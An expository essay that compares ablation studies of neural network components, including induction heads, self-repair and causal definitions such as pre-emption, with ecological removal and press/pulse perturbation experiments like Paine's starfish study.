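# Ablation and Importance in Neural Networks: Lessons from Ecological Removal Experiments

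## Learning what a part does by removing it

In ecology, a removal experiment takes a species out of a community and records how the rest changes. Researchers who study artificial neural networks run a similar test called ablation, in which they disable one component, such as a neuron or a whole layer, and measure how the output changes. Both methods aim to show how much the part matters. Ecologists have run removal experiments since the 1960s, and they have learned not to treat the size of the change as a direct measure of a species' importance, because the remaining species often make up for some of the loss. It is less clear how far this lesson applies to neural networks.

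### Paine's starfish

The best-known removal experiment began in June 1963 at Mukkaw Bay, on the Pacific coast of Washington State. Most ecologists of the time watched ecosystems and described the patterns they saw. Robert Paine, a zoologist at the University of Washington, argued that nobody could really understand an ecosystem without tinkering with it, according to University of Washington Magazine's *Tiny island off Washington coast is a land of discovery*. He kept the top predator, the starfish *Pisaster ochraceus*, off a strip of rocky shore about eight metres long and two metres high, and left an adjacent strip alone as a control. He ran line transects across both strips at irregular intervals and recorded the number and density of the larger invertebrates and the algae.

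The control strip continued to look the same. On the strip without starfish, Paine (1966) reported in *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity*, barnacles had taken 60 to 80 per cent of the space by September. By the following June, small, fast-growing mussels and goose barnacles were crowding out those barnacles. Most of the algae were disappearing, and the chitons and larger limpets had moved away for lack of space and food. The number of species fell from 15 to eight. Paine's explanation was that mussels win the competition for bare rock unless something eats them, so a predator that eats them keeps space open for other species. A sponge and the sea slug that grazes on it also disappeared, although they had no direct interaction with *Pisaster*, which eats neither.

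The experiment had one treated strip and one control, and Paine noted that the changes had not yet reached an equilibrium. He later called the paper "a rush job", and began to think the finding was general only after a similar result in New Zealand. *Revisiting Paine’s 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment, the Most-Cited Empirical Article* (Lafferty and Suchanek, 2016) reports both details. It also points out that the fall from 15 to eight concerns only species that occupy the rock itself, which most people citing the experiment leave out. Other animals live on the mussels' shells, between them and in the silt underneath. When ecologists included species living on top of others at Tatoosh Island, in the same state, they counted about 45 with the starfish present and over 300 where mussels had taken over. So the same removal lowers diversity or raises it several times over, depending on what one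 counts. Paine coined the word "keystone" for species like the starfish in 1969, and the label has been disputed since.

### Ablation in a language model

A language model predicts how a text continues. It represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a vector, a list of perhaps hundreds or thousands of numbers. In a transformer, the usual design, these vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and usually an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes each token's vector separately.

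Heads and MLPs do not pass their results along a chain. Each one adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and components in later layers take their input from that sum. For the last token in a text, the sum at the end of the stack is

x = e + Σ a_h + Σ m_l

where e is the vector the token started with, a_h is the output of attention head h, and m_l is the output of the MLP in layer l. A normalisation step then rescales x to a standard size (similar steps usually come before each layer's components as well), and a fixed matrix turns the result into logits, one raw score for every possible next token. A last calculation converts logits into probabilities. One trip through all of this is a forward pass. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what each component computes, and a forward pass leaves them as they are.

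An ablation replaces one of the terms in the sum. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a collection of texts, and resample ablation with the component's output on a different text. The choice of replacement can change the result considerably.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) is a counterpart to Paine's study and used zero ablation. It examined induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text has contained "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head raises the logit of the token that followed "Mrs" the first time. Olsson and colleagues suspected that these heads account for most of in-context learning, by which they meant that models predict late tokens in a text better than early ones. They measured this as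 the loss, a penalty for poor prediction, at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. They then removed heads one at a time from small models of one to six layers, at many points in training, and tested each ablated model on 10,000 stretches of text. They performed more than 50,000 ablations in total.

In models that had attention heads but no MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. Olsson and colleagues regard the same evidence as only suggestive for models with MLPs, and they ran no ablations on their full-scale models. Oddly, they also found that removing most of the *other* heads increased in-context learning. Their explanation is that a damaged model gets worse at predicting tokens it could otherwise have predicted without help from the context, which leaves more for the induction heads to improve. This loosely resembles the mussel beds,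 where the direction of the effect also depended on the measure. But the mussels brought in hundreds of species that had not been there, while the model's in-context learning score rose because the baseline used to calculate it changed.

Researchers use results like these in three main ways. The first is to look for circuits, small groups of components that together carry out some behaviour. For example, an induction head needs a partner head in an earlier layer that copies information from each token to the next, and ablation can help to check this account. In a comment that Olsson and colleagues printed with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described replacing the partner head's attention with an idealised version that attended only to the previous token. This recovered 99 per cent of the performance that ablating the head would have lost. A simple idealisation of the induction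 head recovered about 65 per cent, and allowing for longer matches added another 10.

Engineers also use ablation for pruning, where they permanently delete components to get a smaller model that needs less compute. Results from pruning and from other ablations are both used to support claims about where in a network a behaviour resides, but it seems worth separating pruning from such claims. Someone who prunes a head needs to know only that the model works without it, so it helps if other heads compensate, at least when heads are removed one at a time. That compensation is a problem for anyone claiming that the head played no part in the behaviour, because the claim is about the intact model.

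### The inference from a small change

In both ablation studies and removal experiments, researchers infer that a part matters little if removing it changes little. This inference resembles an assumption that statisticians call causal faithfulness. *Best practices for moving from correlation to causation in ecological research*, by Correia, Dee and colleagues, states it loosely as the rule that if two variables are statistically independent, neither has a causal relationship with the other. For example, if aphid numbers do not vary with ladybird numbers after allowing for pesticides and any other common cause, one concludes that ladybirds do not affect aphids. Correia and colleagues class this among the assumptions that no amount of data can verify. A removal experiment provides stronger evidence than a survey because the experimenter has actually changed something, but inferring "no role"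 from "no visible effect" can still fail in the same way, because two effects can cancel.

Compensation is the main way they cancel. The term means a change in the remaining parts that offsets some of the effect of a removal. Write c for what the part was contributing and r for what the others make up once it has gone. The experiment shows only

observed change = c − r.

Removing a part that contributed one unit has a measured effect of one unit if the other parts don't compensate. Removing a part that contributed ten units has the same measured effect if the other parts replace nine of them, so a single removal can't distinguish the two cases.

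A candidate for r in Paine's strip was a small predatory snail, *Thais*, which also eats barnacles. With the starfish gone, its density rose 10- to 20-fold. This had no apparent effect on diversity, though Paine thought the snails undoubtedly slowed the mussels down. A snail drills one barnacle at a time and leaves the empty shell on the rock, whereas a starfish can take 20 to 60 at once and clear a patch. The snails therefore didn't fully compensate for the missing starfish, and the removal revealed the starfish's importance. Had the snails been better at clearing rock, the two strips might have ended up looking alike, and someone with only the species counts would have had no reason to think the starfish did anything.

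Olsson and colleagues warn of the same possibility in their own results. They suggest that an MLP might rely on two attention heads and yet function reasonably well with one. They also point out that normalisation can mask a head's importance when another head does something similar. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the residual stream in one direction, everything else adds 3 at right angles to it, and normalisation divides by the length of the total. The intact stream is (4, 3), with length 5, so the value in the heads' direction is 0.8 after normalisation. Removing one head leaves (2, 3), with length about 3.6, and the normalised value falls to 0.55. The model has lost half of the heads' signal, but what reaches the logits falls by only 31 per cent, even though no remaining component has changed its output. In larger models, later components do change their outputs, which researchers call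 self-repair.

An experiment's design affects how much of this compensation it can detect. For their main results, Olsson and colleagues recorded every head's attention pattern in the intact model, then forced the ablated model to use the same patterns. This prevented one form of compensation, because later heads could not redirect their attention in response to the removal. The equivalent in Paine's experiment would have been to hold the number of snails at its original level.

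### Earlier comparisons between the two systems

Direct comparisons between ablation and species removal are scarce. Olsson and colleagues compare ablation to a technique from genetics instead, calling it "loosely similar to a genetic 'knockout' experiment", in which a geneticist disables a gene to learn its function. They use the comparison only to explain the method.

A much more thorough comparison exists between ecosystems and neural networks as such, with no reference to ablation. Power, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *What can ecosystems learn?*, start from a standard model of competing species, given here as Power and colleagues (2016) corrected it in an erratum:

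dx_i/dt = (m_i x_i / k_i) · (k_i + Σ ω_ij x_j)

Here x_i is the density of species i, m_i its growth rate, and k_i the density it would reach without competitors. The number ω_ij is the effect of species j on species i, and the community matrix is the full table of these numbers. Power and colleagues match species densities to the activations of neurons in a neural network, the effect of one species on another to the strength of a connection, and the community matrix to the weight matrix. In both systems, each unit changes according to a weighted sum of the other units' values.

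Others had noticed that much before, but Power and colleagues also examined how the connections change. They show that natural selection on individuals weakens the competition between two species at a rate proportional to the product of their population densities, x_i x_j. Similarly, Hebb's rule, an old and simple learning rule for neural networks, changes a connection in proportion to the product of the two activations. In their simulations, a community of 400 species that had evolved under two alternating climates later returned to one of the two corresponding compositions, even after 80 per cent of its composition had been randomised.

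A community model and a network model can share an equation, which is a good reason to take the comparison seriously, but it does not extend as far as a transformer. The networks are Hopfield networks, in which every unit connects to every other and activity circulates until it settles. All the interactions in the community model are competitive, and in the simulations any two species affect each other equally. The model leaves out predators and their prey, so it cannot represent *Pisaster* eating mussels. Power and colleagues note that they did not investigate networks with layers or asymmetric connections, and a transformer has both. Hebb's rule also uses no error signal, whereas language models are trained by reducing an error. Finally, Power and colleagues disturbed the densities of species and watched the community recover, rather than permanently removing a species.

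### Where the two systems differ

Feedback is probably the most important difference. On a shore, fewer starfish means more mussels, more mussels means less room for algae and less food for grazers, and each of these changes can affect the others. In a forward pass, influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones. If a researcher ablates a head in layer 10, nothing in layer 9 can respond for that token. Feedback does occur when the model writes a long text, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next pass, but many ablation studies measure a single prediction and so don't capture it.

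Species also breed, die and move in from elsewhere. Paine's strip was in a different state in September than in the following June, and the snails needed time to multiply. A network with fixed weights has no populations. After an ablation, a component may output larger or smaller numbers, but it still computes them by the same rule, and the response ends with the forward pass. Only further training can produce anything like a slow recovery.

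Researchers can observe the interactions in a neural network much more fully than ecologists can observe those in an ecosystem. Ecologists mostly have to infer who affects whom, and how strongly, from diets, surveys and the removals themselves. With a network, researchers can read every weight and record every neuron on as many inputs as they like. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay on why artificial networks are easier to study than brains, lists the ability to record every neuron as the first advantage. But researchers can't always understand the weights they read. Olsson and colleagues worked out from the weights how induction heads operate in small attention-only models, but could not do so for models with MLPs.

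The controls are also better. Paine compared his strip with its neighbour, which was similar but not identical. Researchers can compare an ablated network with the same network intact, running on the same text, so any difference between the two runs comes from the ablation. They can then undo the removal and try the next head, 50,000 times if necessary. Computing time does set a limit, since larger models have more heads and each test on them takes longer.

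Ecological removals may be easier to interpret in one respect, because a shore without starfish also occurs in nature. Paine described one in Costa Rica, where small snails were the only predators and mussels and barnacles covered the rock. By contrast, a head's output may never have been exactly zero during training, so some of the damage after a zero ablation could come from the unusual replacement value and not from the loss of the head.

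## What it can mean to call a part important

Calling an attention head important to an answer may mean that it contributed to the answer, that the answer would have been worse without it, that it is enough by itself to produce the answer, or that nothing else could take its place. People could call Paine's starfish important in the same four senses. Each claim needs its own test, because some can be true of a part when others are false.

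### Four claims and their tests

To say that a part contributes is to make a claim about the intact system, so the most direct test removes nothing. Because a transformer's components add their outputs to the residual stream, a researcher can calculate how much one component's output raised the logit of the model's preferred token during an ordinary forward pass. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used this measure alongside ablation, and the two disagreed in most layers of their model. On a shore, the nearest equivalent is to record what the starfish eat, but this is less useful because an ecologist can't add up diets to calculate the number of species.

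A part is usually called necessary if the outcome would be worse without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing the component makes the behaviour disappear, and gives ablation as the test.

A component is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. The most direct test is to ablate everything else, as *Retrieval and competition* (2026) did with a suspected circuit in a protein model. Patching is a less strict test. The researcher runs the model on a text that lacks the relevant information, replaces one component's output with its output on a text that has it, and checks whether the behaviour appears. The rest of the network keeps running, so a successful patch shows only that the component is sufficient with that support. Ecologists have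 no real counterpart to the stricter test, because a predator such as a starfish would starve if every other species were removed.

It is hardest to show that nothing else could replace the part. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) offers a partial test, which is to remove the part and check whether ablating any other component now does more damage than before. A component whose effect grows in this way is a candidate backup, meaning one that matters little in the intact network but much more once another component is gone. Finding no backup rules out only the components tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, treat uniqueness as a separate claim that requires ruling out the alternatives within a defined class of mechanisms. This requirement may be hard to meet. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026)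 cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, including one in which no single connection was indispensable.

The tests can disagree even when nothing compensates. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved this with a construction that needs only two components. Suppose a model answers "yes" if the outputs of two heads add up to more than zero, and "no" if they add up to less. On text A each head writes 1, so the answer is "yes". On text B each writes −0.5, so the answer is "no". A researcher then tests one head on text B:

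| Test on text B | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 | no |
| Ablate one head | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | no |
| Patch one head with its output from text A | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | yes |

Each head contributes half of the total, and patching either one can change the answer, but neither is necessary. Neither head changes its output when the other is ablated, so this isn't self-repair. Ablating a head removes its output on text B, which has size 0.5, whereas patching it adds the difference between its outputs on the two texts, which has size 1.5. Neither of these sizes limits the other. Khemais found a similar combination in a small transformer trained on an artificial task.

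*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which every subset of components that includes the important ones must be sufficient for the output. Even this definition does not always single out one part. If only the "no" on text B matters, one could list either head alone as important, and the condition would hold.

### From a removal to a claim about contribution

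An argument from the size of an ablation's effect to the size of a part's contribution needs four premises:

1. The intervention removes only the target.
2. The rest of the system behaves as before.
3. The measured output captures the function in question.
4. The result holds beyond the tested inputs.

A simple programming mistake can make an intervention miss its target. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, studied the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task where the model had to complete a repeated four-word sequence. Within each layer, a matrix mixes the heads' outputs before they join the residual stream. Huang found existing code that tried to zero a head after this mixing, and so deleted a slice of the combined output instead. This is like an ecologist removing a few individuals of every species instead of all the individuals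 of one. The faulty scores had almost no correlation with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads. Even when the code is correct, the result can depend on which value replaces the original activation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons.

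The choice of what to measure can also hide damage. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy on them. It scored 99.5 per cent on the copying task, where an ablation could make the model much less confident without changing its top choice. Measuring the log-probability of the correct answer reveals changes in both cases. Paine's decision to count only species living on the rock itself similarly limited which effects of a removal he could detect.

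To test whether the results held on new inputs, Huang picked the five most important heads using half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. This is good evidence that the effect is real for sequences of this kind, but much weaker evidence that the heads are specialised for copying, since ablating them also hurt arithmetic. The extra damage to copying was not clearly more than chance would produce (p = 0.078), and a larger rerun gave even weaker evidence of a difference (p = 0.274).

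Compensation violates only the premise that the rest of the system behaves as before. The snails that multiplied on Paine's strip did not undo the removal of the starfish or make his species counts wrong. Taken literally, the premise is false for almost any head ablation because, as Khemais points out, removing a head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer and so generally changes that MLP's output. The size and direction of the response are therefore what matter.

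In the earlier formula, observed change = c − r, a part's necessity depends on c − r, so ablation still measures it correctly however much the other parts compensate. A small change doesn't settle whether the part contributes, because that depends on c alone. A large change is still good evidence of a contribution, provided that the other parts are offsetting the loss and not adding to it.

Neuroscientists make a similar inference when they study brain damage. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes them as assuming that a region was involved in a behaviour if damaging the region impairs the behaviour. This assumption does not imply that a region whose loss causes no deficit was doing nothing.

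### Pre-emption and actual causation

Philosophers have a standard example of how that conclusion goes wrong. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy's throw were removed. Suzy's rock is still obviously the one that broke it. This is called pre-emption, where the actual cause acts before a backup cause that would have produced the same outcome.

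The example is a problem for the legal "but-for" test, under which A causes B if B would not have happened without A. The philosopher David Lewis gave this idea its modern form in 1973. He later accepted that such dependence is enough for causation but not required, as Mueller (2024) recounts in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. Correia and colleagues give ecologists a similar working definition, that X causes Y if perturbing X changes Y, and Suzy's throw fails that test too.

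*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) keeps the but-for test but applies it with some other facts held fixed. X is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and changing X would have prevented the outcome with some set of other variables held at their actual values. X must also contain nothing superfluous, so the combination of dropping a cigarette and sneezing does not count as a cause of a fire.

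For the bottle, Halpern's model amounts to three rules:

Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws and Suzy does not hit

bottle shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

In the actual case, both throw but only Suzy hits. If we remove Suzy's throw and let everything else respond, Billy hits and the bottle shatters. But if we remove her throw and hold "Billy hits" at its actual value of "no", the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle shatters without it whichever variables we hold at their actual values.

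McGrath and colleagues suggest that this framework may help with self-repair. They ask whether the layer that had the effect in the intact network or the circuits that compensate after an ablation are responsible for an output, but they don't answer. Their toy model of self-repair has the same structure as the bottle example. One component supplies a value u, and a later one supplies u only when the first is not working. Ablating the first leaves the output at u, but ablating it while holding the later one at zero reduces the output to zero. The component that acted in the intact network is therefore the cause by Halpern's definition.

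Researchers can run this test on a real network by freezing later components at their original values, much as Olsson and colleagues froze attention patterns. On Paine's shore, keeping the snail population constant would have been a second intervention with its own side effects.

The definition does not settle every case, because what counts as a cause depends on which variables the causal model includes. If the model of the bottle contains only the two throws and the shattering, Suzy and Billy become interchangeable, and only the two throws together count as a cause. In a network, someone has to choose between neurons, heads and layers, and decide how far a logit must fall before the outcome counts as prevented. The bottle may also be the wrong analogy for a network. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensating parts are already at work in the intact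 model, whereas Billy's rock never touches the bottle.

Holding other things fixed can also give a part too much credit. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If the poison is held fixed, the victim's survival depends on the antidote, so under the definition the bodyguard is a cause of the survival. That seems wrong, since there would have been no poison without the antidote. A network could contain a similar pair, with one head raising a logit and a later MLP lowering it by the same amount in response. If we freeze the MLP, the head looks decisive, although the two together leave the logit unchanged. Halpern handles the coffee example by also considering how normal the imagined situation is, but it is hard to say what "normal" would mean for a half-frozen network.

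### What ablation does measure, and what it misses

Ablation is still a valid measurement. McGrath and colleagues show that it exactly equals the total effect, which is the effect of changing one part while all the others are free to respond. Because the intact network is an exact control, there are also no hidden confounders. On this view, compensation is part of the effect of removing a component, so it isn't an error in the result.

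Ablation also compares well with the evidence it was meant to improve on. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) criticises claims that rest on appealing pictures or on what makes a neuron respond. Other researchers found that ablating one well-known neuron, which seemed to track whether a text was positive or negative, had little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment. Leavitt and Morcos want causal hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. They take the vague claim that feature-selective neurons are important, replace "important" with "necessary", and predict that ablating those neurons will lower accuracy. In their strongest version, they predict a loss in proportion to each neuron's selectivity and compare it with the loss from ablating patterns spread across many neurons.

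McGrath and colleagues cite a paper by Leavitt and Morcos as suggesting ablation as a "gold standard", but Leavitt and Morcos are more guarded. They point out that the rest of the network was trained with the neuron present, so ablating it afterwards can't show whether the network needed to learn such neurons at all. They had tested this by training networks with a penalty on class selectivity, the tendency of a neuron to respond to some categories more than others, and found that the networks could largely do without it. The equivalent question in ecology is whether a shore that had never had starfish would have developed a similar community.

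Mueller objects that ablating parts one at a time systematically misses causes. Mueller classes backup heads and the compensation that McGrath and colleagues observed as pre-emption, and adds the case where two causes act at once. Suppose two neurons each send a signal of 3 to a third, whose output follows a logistic curve, which flattens out near 1. The output is 0.998 with both signals, 0.953 with one, and 0.5 with neither. Removing either neuron alone barely changes the output, so each looks almost irrelevant. Mueller expects single ablations to find a primary component and miss its backup, but this is true only if the backup doesn't fully replace the primary component. A perfect backup would hide the primary component too, just as Billy's throw hides Suzy's.

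A part can also matter to an intermediate step without visibly affecting the final output. Mueller tested this on Pythia 70M, a small language model with an internal feature that helps it continue lists. An earlier analysis measured effects on the predicted token and did not explain where this feature came from. When Mueller measured effects on the feature itself, he also found parts that detect numbers and increasing sequences.

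Mueller argues that missing even a few causes could matter, because some kinds of feature may be redundant more often than others, which would bias the omissions. Partial causes could still show up if networks work by degrees, but researchers usually apply a cut-off that turns graded effects into a yes or no. The worry about bias is reasonable, but Mueller had little direct evidence for it. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated truly simultaneous redundant causes in a large language model, and that effects in networks usually add up, which leaves each part with a measurable share. Mueller also concludes that tests of this kind are still the most workable ones available.

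Mueller advises injecting activity as well as removing it, and counting a part as a cause if either intervention affects the behaviour. This test would count both heads in Khemais's example as causes. It can also give false positives. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a case from Makelov and colleagues in which patching changed the answer through a route that the network had not been using.

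Later work has mostly tried to limit the claims without giving up the method. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts that redundant causes can each play a role even though removing one changes nothing, but argues that everyone who infers causes from interventions faces this problem and that suitable controls can address it. Joshi and colleagues, including Mueller, hold that ablating a circuit shows that it affects behaviour on the tested prompts, but not that it is *the* circuit for the behaviour. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

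They also hold that evidence about average effects cannot establish that a part is necessary for a particular prompt. This is less of an obstacle in practice, since a researcher can rerun that prompt without the part. But, as they say, a claim of necessity has no definite meaning until someone specifies what stays fixed, and if a component has a backup, the answer can depend entirely on whether the backup is free to respond.

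## Press and pulse perturbations, and the effects each one measures

Ecologists also have to decide what stays fixed when they disturb a community. They cannot hold a population of snails constant, so in practice they choose how long to wait before measuring. Edward Bender, Ted Case and Michael Gilpin worked out the consequences of this choice in *Perturbation Experiments in Community Ecology* (1984), and later work still uses their two terms. In a pulse perturbation, the experimenter changes a species' numbers once and watches the community recover. In a press perturbation, the experimenter maintains the change until the other species settle at new levels. Keeping a species out completely is a press. Paine's removal experiment was a press, although he reported his results before the other species had settled.

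If half the starfish on a shore disappear overnight, mussels immediately start dying less often, because starfish eat them. The algae that need bare rock are not yet affected, because the mussels have had no time to spread. An early measurement after a pulse therefore gives the direct effect, which is the effect of changing one part while all others are held at their original values. By the end of a press, every species has had time to respond to every other, so the press measures the total effect, which ecologists call the net effect. It combines the direct effect with indirect effects, which pass through at least one other species.

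On Paine's strip, barnacles spread first and mussels later crowded them out. A study that ended after the first summer would have found that starfish harm barnacles, while a longer one might have found that starfish protect them by eating the mussels.

It is hard to know how early to measure. Aguilar, Suweis and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the temporal dependence of ecological interaction measures*, reanalysed an experiment that kept three grasshopper species in field enclosures at different starting densities. The original analysis covered only day 28, the last day. Aguilar and colleagues also estimated the interactions at intermediate times and found that many changed sign during the experiment. Some of these changes may be noise, but they also found a sign change in a noise-free model of yeast growing on galactose, a sugar. Yeast can also feed on ethanol, so adding a little ethanol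 speeds up its growth at first. The larger yeast population then uses up the galactose sooner and has to live on ethanol alone, which supports slower growth. Someone who measured late would conclude that ethanol inhibits yeast, even though the yeast can feed on it throughout. Aguilar and colleagues recommend measuring over short periods, or extrapolating back to them, if the aim is to find direct interactions.

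A single species' late response can also reverse its early one. Holt (2008), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Resource Pulses*, models a glut of food that lets a population outgrow its normal supply. With suitable numbers in the model's equation, a population that is usually 10 rises to 30 after the glut, then falls to about 4 in the next generation.

### A resource and two consumers

A small model makes the difference between the two measurements exact. Let R be the amount of some resource, such as algae, and let C1 and C2 be the numbers of two grazers that eat it, all in arbitrary units:

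dR/dt = R(10 − R − C1 − C2)

dC1/dt = C1(R − 1 − C1)

dC2/dt = C2(R − 1 − C2)

Each bracket is a per-capita growth rate, a population's growth relative to its size. The resource grows more slowly when it is crowded or there are more grazers. Each grazer grows faster when there is more of the resource and more slowly when there are more of its own kind. The two grazers have no direct effect on each other.

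At equilibrium every bracket equals zero. Each grazer then stands at R − 1, so R = 10 − 2(R − 1), which gives R = 4 and C1 = C2 = 3. If C1 is taken out for good, the result depends on whether C2 can respond:

| Situation | R | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| C1 removed, C2 held at 3 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| C1 removed, C2 free to respond | 5.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

C1 was keeping the resource down by 3 units, but removing it raises the resource by only 1.5, because C2 multiplies on the extra food and offsets half of C1's direct effect. In the earlier formula, c is 3 and r is 1.5, so an ecologist who carries out the press measures c − r, which is 1.5.

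A pulse instead shows direct effects, provided the experimenter measures immediately. Suddenly removing 0.1 units of C1 from the intact community raises the resource's per-capita growth rate at once from 0 to 0.1 and leaves that of C2 at 0. A measurement at that moment shows that each unit of C1 lowers the resource's growth rate by 1 and that C1 has no direct effect on C2. The model has nearly settled again after one unit of time, but between about 0.2 and 0.8 units the resource grows more slowly than it would have without the pulse. A measurement in that interval would suggest that C1 helps the resource to grow.

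Ecologists collect the direct effects in an interaction matrix, A. Each entry is the change in the row species' per-capita growth rate caused by one more unit of the column species. For this model the matrix is:

| A | R | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| C2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In *Interaction Matrices as Unifying Tools for Navigating Ecological Complexity*, Terry, Tabi and colleagues found interaction matrices in 36 per cent of the community ecology papers that *Ecology Letters* published in 2023.

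Bender, Case and Gilpin showed that a pulse reveals the entries of A, and that a press reveals the entries of its negative inverse, −A⁻¹. The reason takes two lines of algebra. Write N for the list of population sizes and g for the list of growth rates that the species would have at very low numbers, here 10, −1 and −1. At equilibrium, g + AN = 0, so N = −A⁻¹g. If someone permanently changes the growth rates by an amount p, for example by steady harvesting, the populations therefore change by −A⁻¹p. For this model the negative inverse is:

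| −A⁻¹ | R | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| C1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| C2 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |

The C1 column gives the effects of a press on C1. Lowering C1's growth rate by 4.5 changes its abundance by −4.5 × 2/3 = −3, which is just enough to eliminate it. The same press changes R and C2 by −4.5 × −1/3 = 1.5 each. R and C2 therefore rise to 5.5 and 4.5, as they did after the removal. The direct effect of C1 on R comes from A. Each unit of C1 lowers the resource's growth rate by 1, and the resource limits itself at a strength of 1, so losing 3 units of C1 with C2 held fixed raises R by 3.

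The entry between C1 and C2 is zero in A and −1/3 in the inverse. A press experiment would find that the two grazers compete, which is correct as a net effect, but they compete only through their shared food.

Lowering C1 by 3 takes a cut of 4.5 in growth rate, because the remaining resource becomes more plentiful and helps C1 recover. Higashi and Nakajima (1995), in *Indirect Effects in Ecological Interaction Networks*, call these returning influences "boomerang effects" and use pest control as their example. Killing a crop pest leaves more crop for the survivors and starves the pest's predators, and both changes help the pest recover. A competitor of the pest can instead add to the decline, because it multiplies as the pest becomes scarcer and then keeps the pest's numbers down.

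The entry of −1/3 refers to a change in C1's growth rate. Dividing it by C1's response to the same press, 2/3, gives the effect of a change in C1's numbers, which is −1/2 per unit of C1. These figures are easy to confuse when comparing studies. Novak, Yeakel and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing species interactions to understand press perturbations*, tried to sort out the different matrices ecologists had been using, and they distinguish presses on growth rates from presses on abundances, which include species removals.

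### Adding up the paths

The inverse matrix gives the total effect without explaining where it comes from. Higashi and Nakajima split it into contributions from separate paths. Along a path, one multiplies the direct effects. C1 lowers the resource, with a factor of −1, and the resource supports C2, with a factor of 1, so the path from C1 through R to C2 contributes −1. One then adds up all the paths, including those that go round a loop several times. If D is the interaction matrix with the effects of species on themselves taken out, and the other entries are scaled by each species' self-limitation (which is 1 throughout this model), the sum is

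I + D + D² + D³ + …

where I, the identity matrix, stands for the original disturbance, D for the direct effects, D² for all paths of two steps, and so on. Gómez-Ambrosi and Calleja-Solanas (2025), in *Measures of net effects in signed social and ecological networks*, extend the same sum to networks of any kind in which links have a direction, a strength and a sign.

Adding the contributions of all paths works only if they shrink toward zero as the paths get longer. This requires the spectral radius of D, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, to be below 1. In the two-consumer model it is √2, or about 1.4, so the sum diverges. The contributions from C1 to R are −1, 2, −4, 8 and so on, and their running total never approaches the correct value of −1/3.

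The trouble appears in a hand calculation that updates one species at a time. With C1 removed and C2 held at 3, R goes to 7. C2 then goes to 6, R drops to 4, C2 returns to 3, and R goes back to 7, so R alternates between 7 and 4 without end. In the differential equations, both species adjust gradually and together, and R settles at 5.5.

When the sum of paths does not converge, Gómez-Ambrosi and Calleja-Solanas regard net effects as undefined and suggest shrinking all the interactions until it does, as a substitute. Zelnik, Galiana and colleagues (2024), in *How collectively integrated are ecological communities?*, keep the inverse matrix, which can still exist, and conclude only that it can no longer be explained as a sum of paths. The two-consumer model supports the second view, because its inverse gives the right equilibrium. Halving every interaction makes the sum converge but puts the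 rise in R at 1.2 instead of 1.5. Shrinking may be more reasonable for social networks, which often have no equilibrium.

Zelnik and colleagues propose the spectral radius as a measure of how much a community behaves as a whole, which they call collectivity. They simulated 5,000 communities drawn from pools of 50 species and removed species one at a time. In communities with low collectivity, most of the impact fell on species that interacted directly with the missing one. As collectivity rose, distant species came to be affected about as much as near ones. In a separate test, they disturbed all the species' growth rates at once and tried to predict the long-term response from the early response. The predictions were less accurate when collectivity was higher. This suggests that short experiments are a poor substitute for long ones in the communities where indirect effects matter most.

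### The same calculation in a neural network

A neural network also has direct effects that combine along paths. Take a linear network, in which every component's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier components, and let B be the matrix of those weights. The total effects are

I + B + B² + B³ + …

which is the same sum, but here it always ends. A forward pass has no feedback, so no path can be longer than the number of components, and all higher powers of B are zero. The spectral radius is zero however large the weights are. Zelnik and colleagues note that hierarchical structures greatly reduce collectivity in ecological communities because they limit feedback, and a forward pass is the limiting case.

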